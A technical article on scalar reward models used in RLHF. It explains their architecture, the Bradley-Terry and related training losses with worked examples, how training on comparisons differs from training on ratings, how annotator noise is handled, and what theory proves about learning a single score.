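# Scalar reward models for language models: training, expressive limits and generalisation across kinds of input

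## What a scalar reward model is and what it is used for

A scalar reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like the response. Developers use these models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce responses that score higher. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, compares the reward model's role to that of the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning. Unlike a game, which awards points by fixed rules, a reward model has to be learned from people's preferences.

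People can readily say which of two answers is better, but a training algorithm needs a number for every answer it tries, and nobody will look at most of those answers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked with simulated robots and Atari games. They found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than absolute scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning. Having a person score a system through hundreds or thousands of hours of practice would still be too expensive, so they collected comparisons on less than 1% of the system's interactions, fitted a model to predict those comparisons, and used it to score the rest.

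### The pipeline

To apply this procedure to a language model, developers start with a model that can already follow instructions, sample several responses from it to each of many prompts, and pay labelers to say which responses they prefer. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, the first model (called the *policy* in reinforcement learning) produces new responses, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

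*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its InstructGPT models this way. A team of 40 contractors supplied the labels, which were demonstrations of good answers for about 13,000 prompts and rankings of model outputs for 33,000. The reward model learned from the rankings. The reinforcement learning stage then ran on 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

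The score is not quite all that the policy maximises. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, whose method InstructGPT followed, used the reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_0$ the model from which the policy started. The second term charges the policy for making a response much more likely than it was at the start, and $\beta$ sets the price. This discourages the policy from settling on a single kind of output. It also keeps responses fairly close to the text on which the reward model trained, where there is more reason to trust the scores.

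Developers can also use the score without reinforcement learning. In *best-of-n* sampling, they draw n responses from the policy and keep the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. In data filtering, they generate training examples with a model and keep only those that score well. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, survey all these uses for reasoning tasks and conclude that the right type of reward model depends on the use.

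### Inside the model

The standard architecture is a small change to an ordinary language model. Such a model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes at each token a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers that depends on that token and on everything before it. Its last layer normally turns the hidden state into a probability for each possible next token. To make a reward model, developers swap that layer for a linear one with a single output and apply it to the hidden state of the last token, which is the only one that depends on the whole prompt and the whole response. With $h$ for that hidden state, the score is

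$$r(x,y) = w\cdot h(x,y) + b,$$

a weighted sum of the entries of $h$ plus a constant. Stiennon and colleagues started from a model that could already summarise, so the new layer was the only part with random initial weights.

A scalar reward model computes its score in one pass through the network. A model that writes out its judgment has to run again for each token, which is the main reason scalar models need less compute.

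When the training data are comparisons, the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, because adding 100 to every score would not change any comparison. A score of 1.9 therefore means little without another score to compare it with. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores after training so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

### Scalar, semi-scalar and generative models

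*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies reward models by their output (a number, a critique with a number, or only text) and by whether they score each answer separately (*pointwise*) or pick the better answer (*pairwise*). The table shows what each combination might return, with invented numbers, for the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?" and two answers. Answer A is "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one." Answer B is "Until it is done."

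| | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | A: 1.9. B: −0.4. | One number for the pair, +2.3; the plus sign means A. |
| Semi-scalar | A critique of A, then 1.9. A critique of B, then −0.4. | A probability of 0.91 on the token that stands for "A is better". |
| Generative | A written critique that ends "A: 8, B: 3". | A written comparison that ends "A is better". |

The usual scalar reward model belongs in the top left cell, and from here on the term means only that kind. Some researchers say *discriminative* instead of *scalar*. The bottom right cell is "LLM-as-a-judge". Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt for it, which has a general-purpose language model compare two answers, give a brief explanation and finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie. Liu, Wang and colleagues' own model, DeepSeek-GRM, is generative and pointwise. It writes a critique and then gives each answer a whole-number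 score from 1 to 10.

A pairwise model cannot evaluate a single answer on its own, and it needs some sort of tournament to rank ten, whereas a pointwise model scores each of the ten so that they can be sorted. A generative model can also produce a different critique each time it runs. If three runs give answer A grades of 8, 7 and 9, and answer B grades of 3, 5 and 4, the totals are 24 and 12. Adding grades in this way can separate answers that a single coarse grade leaves tied. A scalar model would return the same scores on every run, such as 1.9 for A and −0.4 for B.

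Reward models with scalar output layers are also used in mathematical reasoning, with training labels that don't require anyone to compare two responses. An *outcome* reward model is trained to predict whether a solution ends in the correct answer, and a *process* reward model is trained to predict whether each step is sound.

### From paired comparisons to InstructGPT

The statistics are much older than language models. Ernst Zermelo described a method of this kind for ranking chess players in 1929, and in 1952 Bradley and Terry published the model now named after them. They assumed that each item has a hidden positive strength $p$ and that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If each strength is written as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the item's score, the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, much as a difference in Elo ratings predicts the result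 of a chess game. For the egg answers the difference is 2.3, which gives a probability of about 0.91 that a person prefers A. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues replaced the list of strengths with a neural network, which could score behaviour that nobody had compared. Their contractors watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and usually took three to five seconds to choose between them. Most tasks needed at most five hours of this work. To allow for careless answers, the fitting procedure assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

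Stiennon and colleagues brought the method to large language models in 2020, for the narrow task of summarising Reddit posts, and released 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues extended the approach to general instructions, and their labelers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method as one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers. A program can often check those answers directly, so learned scores matter most on tasks without such a check.

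### Pairwise accuracy

The standard test of a reward model uses held-out pairs of responses in which the preferred one is already known, and it doesn't require training a policy. The model scores both responses in each pair, and testers count how often the preferred one gets the higher score. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Only the order of the scores matters, so a model that puts answer A above answer B by 0.01 gets the same credit as one that puts it above by 10. Some benchmarks instead test whether the model gives the highest score to the best of n responses, which guessing would get right one time in n.

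A reward model cannot realistically match human preferences 100% of the time, because people disagree with each other. In the summarisation project by Stiennon and colleagues, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The larger of the two reward models they tested on summaries of news articles, a kind of text absent from its training, matched labelers' choices in 66.5% of pairs, almost as often as labelers matched each other (66.9%). The same model reached 97.2% on an easier set, in which it had to tell a reference summary from a copy with the participants' roles reversed. Accuracy therefore depends on the pairs at least as much as on the model, so comparing figures from different test sets is mostly uninformative.

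An average can also hide a consistent fault. When labelers had improved a summary by making it shorter, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time, which suggests a bias towards longer summaries. The model agreed with labelers on only 62% of the pairs that matter most in training, where both summaries come from policies already trained on human feedback. That was still better than ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary, which had fallen to about 50% on such pairs. Liu, Xu and colleagues warn more generally that accuracy may not reflect how well a reward model works in best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning.

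### A verdict in three parts

In an appendix to the DeepSeek-GRM paper, Liu, Wang and colleagues write that scalar reward models are simple and computationally efficient, but have limited expressivity and struggle to generalise across diverse types of input or to refine their scores at inference time (when the trained model is in use). This opinion is common, and the fact that Liu, Wang and colleagues developed a rival method is no reason to dismiss it. But its three criticisms need quite different evidence.

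Expressivity concerns which preferences a single score can represent. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those choices, because A's score would have to be higher than itself. Judging how much this limit matters requires theorems about what a score can still recover, data on how often human judgments form such cycles, and experiments that train scalar and less restricted models on the same data.

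The claim about types of input conflates format with subject. On format, Liu, Wang and colleagues call a model flexible if it can rate one, two or many responses, which a pointwise scalar model can do. A single response's score is still hard to interpret, though, because the scale has no natural zero. On subject, a model that ranks chat answers well may do badly on mathematics or safety. Benchmarks that report results separately for each subject help test this, especially when the models being compared share training data. Even the DeepSeek-GRM team acknowledges that scalar models still do better on tasks with verifiable answers.

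The claim about refining the score is true in the simplest case. The same text and the same weights give the same number, so averaging 32 repetitions gains nothing. But there are other ways to use extra computation, such as averaging several separately trained reward predictors, which Christiano and colleagues were already doing in 2017. Settling the matter would require measuring how much accuracy each type of model gains from a given amount of extra computation.

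Some evidence bears on all three claims. Experiments that optimise a policy against a learned score can expose faults that pairwise accuracy misses, and developers' reports show which reward models they choose when they are paying for the training run.

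## How the score is trained from comparisons and from ratings

The meaning of a reward model's score depends on the training labels and on the loss, the function that training minimises. Most reward models learn from comparisons, using a loss derived from the Bradley-Terry model. Others learn from ratings of single responses, or from labels that mark a response correct or incorrect. The same network can be trained on any of these, and the scores look alike but carry different information.

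### From strengths to a loss

With strengths written as $e^{r}$, dividing the top and bottom of the Bradley-Terry fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ in terms of the gap between their scores:

$$\Pr(i\text{ beats }j)=\sigma(r_i-r_j),\qquad\text{where }\sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones.

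In a reward model the score $r_\theta(x,y)$ comes from a network with weights $\theta$. Each training example holds a prompt $x$, the response $y_c$ that a person chose and the response $y_r$ that the person rejected. If the choices are independent given the scores, the probability of a whole dataset of $N$ comparisons is the product

$$\prod_{n=1}^{N}\sigma\big(r_\theta(x_n,y_{c,n})-r_\theta(x_n,y_{r,n})\big).$$

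Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit such a model, picks the weights that make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns the sum into something to minimise. Dividing by $N$ gives the average loss per comparison:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x_n,y_{c,n})-r_\theta(x_n,y_{r,n})\big).$$

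Lambert points out that the logarithm has to be taken before averaging, because maximising the average probability is a different objective. If the probability of one observed choice falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the average probability hardly changes, but that example's loss rises by 2.3, so the logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily.

The classical method estimates a separate strength for every item, which takes many comparisons per item. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of competing language models. The Arena had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, so each model took part in more than 26,000 on average. A response in a preference dataset often appears in only one comparison. Estimating separate strengths would be useless there, because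 the winner of a single comparison would get an infinitely high score. Sports statisticians had the same problem with new teams and solved it by predicting strength from facts about the team. Springall published a version in 1973 in which the score is a weighted sum of such facts. A reward model uses the language model's hidden state instead of these facts, so what it learns from one response also applies to others. Sun and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the preference probabilities from such a network converge to the true ones.

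### One comparison, worked through

Suppose a partly trained model scores the two answers about boiling an egg at 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B, and an annotator chose A. The gap is 0.8, so the model's probability for that choice is $\sigma(0.8)=0.690$ and the loss is $-\log 0.690=0.371$.

Training then changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Writing $\Delta$ for the gap, the slope of the loss is

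$$\frac{d}{d\Delta}\big[-\log\sigma(\Delta)\big]=-(1-\sigma(\Delta)),$$

which is −0.310 here. The loss therefore has a gradient of −0.310 with respect to A's score and +0.310 with respect to B's, and a training step tends to raise A and lower B by the same force. The size of the gradient is the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator didn't make.

| Gap (chosen minus rejected) | Probability of the observed choice | Loss | Gradient on each score |
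|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |
| −0.8 | 0.310 | 1.171 | 0.690 |
| 0.0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.371 | 0.310 |
| 2.3 | 0.909 | 0.096 | 0.091 |
| 5.0 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Most of the learning therefore comes from pairs that the model scores in the wrong order or almost equally. The gradient shrinks as the preferred response's lead in score grows but never reaches zero, so training on a pair with only one label always pushes towards a slightly larger lead.

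Conflicting labels stop the score gap from widening further. If 69% of annotators choose A and 31% choose B, the opposing pushes balance when the gap is 0.8, because $0.69\times0.31=0.31\times0.69$. The gap therefore reflects how many people prefer A and doesn't directly measure how much better they think A is. If everyone found A very slightly better, the correct gap would be enormous.

### What the formula assumes about annotators

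Sun and colleagues set out one group of assumptions that leads to this formula. Every response has a fixed utility $r(x,y)$. An annotator $a$ adds a personal bias $b(x,y,a)$ to it and always chooses the response with the higher total, so the only randomness lies in which annotator happens to get the pair. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, then

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=P\big(b_2-b_1<r_1-r_2\big)=\sigma(r_1-r_2),$$

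because $\sigma$ is the cumulative distribution function of that distribution.

With three responses, the differences in bias can't all be independent logistic variables, because the difference between the first and third is the sum of the other two, and two independent logistic variables don't add up to a logistic one. Sun and colleagues resolve this by giving each bias an independent Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with the same spread, since the difference between two such variables is logistic. They add that the formula also follows if the randomness lies in the comparison itself. So with one label per pair, a developer can't tell from a good fit whether people disagree with each other or each person is inconsistent.

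Replacing the logistic distribution with a Gaussian gives Thurstone's 1927 model, in which the preference probability is $\Phi(r_1-r_2)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. When both distributions have the same spread, the two models nearly agree on small gaps. A gap of 0.8 on the logistic scale gives a probability of 0.670 under Thurstone and 0.690 under Bradley-Terry. They differ more on large errors. A pair in the wrong order by 10 points has a loss of 10 under Bradley-Terry and about 18 under Thurstone, so a single mislabelled pair can distort training more under Thurstone. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the logistic form to better empirical fit and mathematical convenience. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a more general probabilistic reward model.

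Some of these assumptions are implausible. One is that the biases have the same spread for every prompt, although people surely disagree more about poems than about sums. If 99% of people prefer the same answer to a sum, the two answers get a score gap of 4.6, and if 60% prefer the same poem, the two poems get a gap of 0.4, regardless of how much each pair differs in quality. If annotators fall into two camps with opposite tastes, the model treats the split as noise around one shared utility.

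The assumption of a fixed utility can fail even when majority preferences form a consistent ranking. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with three responses, compared equally often. The log-odds of preferring A to B are a small number $\varepsilon$, the log-odds of preferring A to C are also $\varepsilon$, and the log-odds of preferring B to C are $5\varepsilon$. No three scores fit these numbers, because the log-odds of preferring A to C would have to be $\varepsilon + 5\varepsilon = 6\varepsilon$. The best Bradley-Terry fit is approximately $8\varepsilon/3$ for A, $10\varepsilon/3$ for B and 0 for C.

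With $\varepsilon=0.1$, 52.5% of people prefer A to B, 52.5% prefer A to C and 62.2% prefer B to C. Majorities rank the responses A, B, C, but the fitted scores are about 0.27, 0.33 and 0, which puts B first. This happens because the fit matches each response's total share of wins, and B's big win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. The example is constructed and its margins are small, so it shows that the reversal can happen but not how often.

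### A score without a zero

A score trained on comparisons has no natural zero, and its zero can even differ from prompt to prompt, as *Helping or Herding?* (2023) notes. A constant $C(x)$ added to the score of every response to the prompt $x$ cancels in the loss:

$$\big(r(x,y_c)+C(x)\big)-\big(r(x,y_r)+C(x)\big)=r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r).$$

When every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, the labels give no basis for ranking an answer about eggs that scores 1.2 above a poem that scores 0.7. The network still gives each prompt some overall level of scores, since all prompts share the same weights, but the loss doesn't measure whether those levels make sense.

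Scores trained from comparisons can end up far from zero. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) presents an NVIDIA dataset in which annotators both rated and compared the same responses. The paper's best Bradley-Terry model gave scores from −33.50 to 2.65 on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired chosen and rejected responses. A response that scored −15 was as likely to be the chosen one as the rejected one.

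Each prompt's constant has no effect on best-of-n sampling, which only compares responses to the same prompt. It also cancels out in reinforcement learning algorithms that judge each response against others to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues used one that samples four responses per prompt and subtracts from each score the average of the other three. But a filter that keeps every response above a fixed score may mostly select prompts with high constants. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend Bradley-Terry scores only for relative filtering, such as keeping the best of ten responses to a prompt.

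The simplest remedy is to shift all scores by the same amount. The constant $b$ in the final layer cancels in every comparison, so the training data don't determine it and developers can set it as they like. Ouyang and colleagues chose the value that gave the labelers' own demonstrations an average score of zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a manual for practitioners, lists subtracting a running mean as another option. A single shift leaves the differences between prompts unchanged.

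To pin down each prompt's constant, *Helping or Herding?* adds a penalty to the training objective. In the form of a loss to minimise, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{centred}}=-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)+\eta\,(r_c+r_r)^2,$$

where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses and $\eta$ is a small positive number. The egg answers have a sum of 1.6, so the penalty is $2.56\eta$. Scores of 0.4 and −0.4 keep the gap of 0.8 and bring the penalty to zero. The motive was to combine several reward models by taking the lowest or the median of their scores, which makes no sense if each model has its own constant for the prompt. Keeping $\eta$ small matters once a prompt has three or more responses, because the sums of all the pairs can be zero only if every score is zero.

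Centring makes scores easier to combine, but it doesn't add information about quality. The penalty pulls the average score of the two answers to a prompt towards zero whether both are terrible or both are excellent.

### Using the strength of a preference

Annotators can often say how much better one response is, and the standard loss ignores this. In HelpSteer2-Preference they chose between "slightly better", "better" and "much better", which the dataset codes as strengths of 1, 2 and 3. Meta's Llama 2 team put such information inside the logistic function as a margin $m$:

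$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r-m).$$

Wang and colleagues proposed a scaled loss that multiplies by the strength instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log\sigma(r_c-r_r).$$

This has the same effect as including the pair $m$ times. For the egg answers, still with a gap of 0.8, the losses are as follows, with gradient sizes in brackets.

| Strength | Standard | Margin | Scaled |
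|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (slightly better) | 0.371 (0.310) | 0.798 (0.550) | 0.371 (0.310) |
| 2 (better) | 0.371 (0.310) | 1.463 (0.769) | 0.742 (0.620) |
| 3 (much better) | 0.371 (0.310) | 2.305 (0.900) | 1.113 (0.930) |

The two formulas look similar in this table but behave differently elsewhere. Suppose the strength is 3. If the model has a gap of 3 in the right direction, the margin loss is still 0.693, the same as the standard loss for a pair the model can't separate, while the scaled loss is 0.146. If the gap is 3 in the wrong direction, the margin loss is 6.00 and the scaled loss is 9.15. Wang and colleagues argue that the scaled version is better because it concentrates on serious errors and gives little weight to correct predictions. The margin version also treats one step on the annotators' scale as one point of score, without an obvious reason.

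Under both variants, $\sigma(\Delta)$ no longer represents the share of people who prefer a response. Suppose that, over many similar pairs, 60% of annotators call the first response much better and 40% call the second slightly better. The scaled loss gives these groups weights of $0.6\times3=1.8$ and $0.4\times1=0.4$, so the fitted probability is 0.82 instead of 0.60. A developer may well want this. Under the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, annotators were to choose "much better" when one answer is correct and the other isn't, and to reserve "slightly better" for pairs that don't differ in correctness or in following instructions. With those labels, the scaled loss gives a factual error three times the weight of a lapse in style.

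Neither variant has become standard. Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team removed the margin after seeing diminishing improvements as they scaled up. In 2025, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA still used the scaled loss to train 70-billion-parameter reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

### Rankings of several responses

To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank four to nine responses at once. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. When the team first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, probably because each response took part in up to eight separate updates. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. With nine responses, the network then runs once per response, or nine times, to cover all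 36 comparisons. Lambert adds that the loss must be averaged over each prompt's pairs, because otherwise a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four.

Splitting a ranking into pairs treats them as independent, which they aren't. If a labeler puts A above B and B above C, the verdict on A and C follows. The Plackett-Luce model avoids the problem by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the responses, then the best of those that remain:

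$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r_j}}.$$

Suppose a third egg answer, "Boil it for an hour", has a score of −0.5. The probability that A wins among all three is 0.613, and the probability that B then beats the third answer is 0.711, so the whole ranking has probability 0.436. Multiplying the three pairwise probabilities gives 0.415 instead, because treating the pairs as independent leaves some probability for cycles, which no ranking can contain. With two responses the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) treats the pairwise and $K$-wise cases together, and Lambert notes that the early Starling chat models used the $K$-wise loss. With either loss, the reward model outputs an ordinary scalar score.

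### Training on ratings

Regression needs no pairs. An annotator gives a single response a rating $s$, and training minimises the squared error

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}=(r_\theta(x,y)-s)^2.$$

Suppose annotators rated egg answer A at 3 and B at 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the model's scores are again 1.2 and 0.4. The squared errors are 3.24 and 2.56, and the gradients are −3.6 and −3.2, so training raises both scores. The comparison loss would raise A's score and lower B's. If the scores were 3.8 and 3.0 instead, the comparison loss would still be 0.371, but regression would lower both scores. Regression fits the level of the scores as well as the gap between them, and it stops changing a score once it equals the rating. When people give the same response different ratings, the best prediction under squared error is their mean.

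A rating can also cover several qualities at once. HelpSteer2, the dataset of ratings that HelpSteer2-Preference extends, has a five-point scale for each of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues trained a model whose final layer has five outputs, one per attribute, each with its own squared error. A weighted sum then reduces the five predictions to a single reward:

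$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{5}w_k\,r_k(x,y).$$

A negative weight on verbosity, for example, lowers the reward of the longer of two otherwise equal answers. The developer has to choose the weights, and the same weights apply to requests for a one-line answer and for an essay. Wang and colleagues tried values between −1 and 1 in steps of 0.1 and chose the weights by performance on RewardBench. They reported their results on the same benchmark, so the five-attribute model was tuned on its own test. They also trained a model on helpfulness alone, which avoids the choice of weights.

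With comparisons, annotators make such trade-offs earlier, when they choose between responses. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines prioritise following the instructions, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. A Bradley-Terry model must learn these trade-offs from the annotators' choices.

For problems with a right answer, the label can be simply $z=1$ for correct or $z=0$ for incorrect. The model turns its score into a probability $q=\sigma(r)$ and minimises the cross-entropy

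$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}=-\big[z\log q+(1-z)\log(1-q)\big].$$

A score of 1.2 then means a 77% chance that the response is correct. The loss is 0.263 if it is correct and 1.463 if it isn't. Bradley-Terry training applies the same formula to the difference between two scores, which is why Sun and colleagues can treat it as a classification problem. A constant added to both scores cancels out in the difference. With a single response nothing cancels it, so a score of zero means even odds that the response is correct.

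In the usual outcome reward model, as Lambert describes it, this loss trains a prediction at every token of a solution towards the label of the final answer. An early step can therefore be labelled "correct" even if it contains a mistake, as long as the solution recovers or reaches the right answer by luck. Process reward models use a label for each step, which costs more to collect. A developer can also pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and use the comparison loss, but Lambert counts the result as a Bradley-Terry model, and its scores are again only relative.

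### What each label keeps and loses

A comparison doesn't record how good either response is, so "A is better" is the same label whether both answers are excellent or barely readable. HelpSteer2-Preference did let annotators mark pairs in which neither response was valid, but it excluded those judgments from training.

A rating records how good a response is on a fixed scale, so a regression model's scores mostly stay within the range of its training ratings. On the HelpSteer2 scale, a helpfulness score near 4 means a perfectly helpful answer to any prompt, and Wang and colleagues recommend such models for filtering data by a fixed threshold. But ratings miss small differences between responses. Annotators rated and compared the same responses, and the two kinds of label mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings.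 Yet when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. The five-point helpfulness scale can't record those preferences, although the other attributes might capture some of them.

Ratings also depend on how each annotator uses the scale. A strict annotator might give egg answers A and B scores of 2 and 1, while a lenient one might give them 4 and 3. Both prefer A by one point. But if the strict annotator rates only A and the lenient one rates only B, the labels are 2 for A and 3 for B, and regression learns the wrong order. Comparisons avoid this problem because the same annotator judges both responses. HelpSteer2 reduced this problem by collecting three to five ratings per response, removing outliers and averaging the rest.

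Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response brings the problem back in a milder form. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one company's annotators handled general, scientific and coding tasks and mostly gave clear verdicts, with ratings clustered near "better" for one response or the other. A second company's annotators handled the multilingual tasks and gave far more ratings near the middle. The paper suggests that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more similar responses. If the difference came from training, a loss scaled by preference strength would give more weight to one company's annotators for no good reason.

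### Epochs, noise and ties

Developers usually train a Bradley-Terry model for only one epoch (a full pass through the training data). Wang and colleagues found that training for more than one epoch produced a much higher loss on held-out pairs and worse results on RewardBench. With their 6,766 training pairs and 128 pairs per update, one epoch was about 53 updates. They trained their regression models for two epochs.

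One explanation is that a model that already ranks every training pair correctly can keep lowering the training loss by increasing the scale of its scores. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but if the model has a held-out pair in the wrong order by 0.8, the loss on that pair rises from 1.17 to 1.78. Squared error doesn't reward this scaling because its target is finite. Scaling can't fully explain the result, since it wouldn't change accuracy, and accuracy also fell. The models were presumably also memorising individual pairs.

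Noisy labels make this worse. Ouyang and colleagues' training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally hard, about 84% of labellers would favour the more popular response in each pair, and the best score gap would be about 1.6. A wider gap would fit the training labels better and new labels worse. To test whether the reward model was learning individual labellers' quirks, the team divided the labellers into five groups, trained on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data, so most of what the models learned was common to the whole pool of contractors.

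HelpSteer2-Preference discarded a large share of its data to reduce noise. Three to five annotators compared each pair, and the team kept the three judgments closest to each other. They dropped the 10% of tasks in which even those three spanned more than two points, and the 22% in which the average rounded to zero. Agreement, on a measure that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more heavily, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Some of that rise follows automatically from deleting dissenting judgments. Retraining the team's best reward model without the cleaning gives better evidence that it helped. Keeping the high-disagreement tasks lowered the model's RewardBench score from 93.7 to 92.7, and using all the judgments for each task lowered it further, to 92.3.

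Annotators in that dataset preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, perhaps because of a bias towards whatever they read last. This noise does not harm the ranking itself, because a scalar model scores each response separately, without any information about its position, and so cannot learn the bias.

The Bradley-Terry formula has only two outcomes, with none for a tie, so many projects make annotators choose one response. Wang and colleagues did this to discourage noncommittal answers, and told annotators to pick the shorter response if two were otherwise tied. That rule works against the bias towards length that reward models often show, but it also adds a preference for brevity to the labels. Ties still appeared when annotators' choices cancelled out, and both HelpSteer preference datasets exclude those pairs from training.

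The loss doesn't require developers to leave ties out. A developer can count a tie as half a win for each response, and the loss is then lowest when the two scores are equal. For the egg answers, the loss would be 0.771, with a gradient of 0.190 that moves the scores closer together. Leaving ties out removes the examples that would most directly teach a model to give equally good responses the same score.

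## What theory proves about a single score

If people's preferences come from a single number for each response, enough comparisons can recover those numbers up to a constant. Training still produces scores when preferences don't work this way, and a few theorems describe what those scores will be and when they will mislead.

### Learning a score from sparse comparisons

When each response appears in only one comparison, N responses come with N/2 comparisons. Sun and colleagues note that estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. The intuition comes from sorting, where quicksort needs about that many to sort N items even if every comparison is perfectly reliable. For 10,000 responses, N log₂ N is about 133,000, while the dataset would have 5,000 comparisons.

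A reward model avoids this problem by using features that responses share. Sun and colleagues' convergence theorem for such models assumes that a fixed embedding, a list of $d$ numbers describing a prompt and a response, contains everything relevant, and that the true reward is a smooth function of those numbers. Under these assumptions, as the number of comparisons $n$ grows, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones, and the gaps between scores approach the true gaps over a large part of the embedding space.

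The score gap between two responses is harder to learn when one is strongly preferred. Raising the probability that it is preferred from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the gap by 0.04, but raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 changes the gap by 0.70. Near 0 or 1, a small error in the probability becomes a large error in the gap, so Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

The theorem gives little idea of how much data is enough. Its bound on the error is proportional to

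$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)s}{(1+\alpha)s+d}}\,\log^2 n,$$

where $s$ measures the smoothness of the preference probabilities and $\alpha$ a further regularity condition. With $s=2$ and $\alpha=1$, the exponent is $-4/(4+d)$. For an embedding of four numbers that is −0.5. For 4,096 numbers, a common size for a hidden state, it is about −0.001, and the $\log^2 n$ factor would keep the bound rising until $n$ passed $e^{2050}$. The real error is presumably much smaller, because preferences probably depend on far fewer than 4,096 features, but the theorem doesn't prove this. It also treats the embedding as fixed, whereas developers usually train the whole network, and it takes for granted that a true reward exists.

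The theory does not require the two responses to answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues argue that comparing across prompts would improve the labels, because the responses would differ more in quality. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and the rewards of the responses to one prompt have a standard deviation of 1, they pick the better response 67.5% of the time. If the average reward also varies between prompts by the same amount, comparisons across prompts raise this to 72.5%. These comparisons would also determine the constant that is otherwise unknown for each prompt's scores. However, the argument relies on people being able to compare an answer about eggs with a poem as reliably as they compare two answers about eggs.

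### When the right order is enough

The size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter for some purposes. For example, best-of-n sampling picks the same response whether the scores are 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 10 and 1,000. Sun and colleagues call a learned score *order-consistent* if it puts every two responses in the same order as the true reward does. Bradley-Terry training is sufficient for ranking but not necessary, because it aims at correct preference probabilities, which imply the correct order.

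Their alternative ignores the pairing. It labels every chosen response 1 and every rejected response 0, then trains an ordinary classifier to tell them apart. The score is the classifier's log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that a response has the label 1. The classifier estimates how likely a response is to beat a random opponent rather than a particular one. Developers can use any off-the-shelf classifier, including decision trees. Sun and colleagues compared the approach with Bradley-Terry in more than 12,000 training runs.

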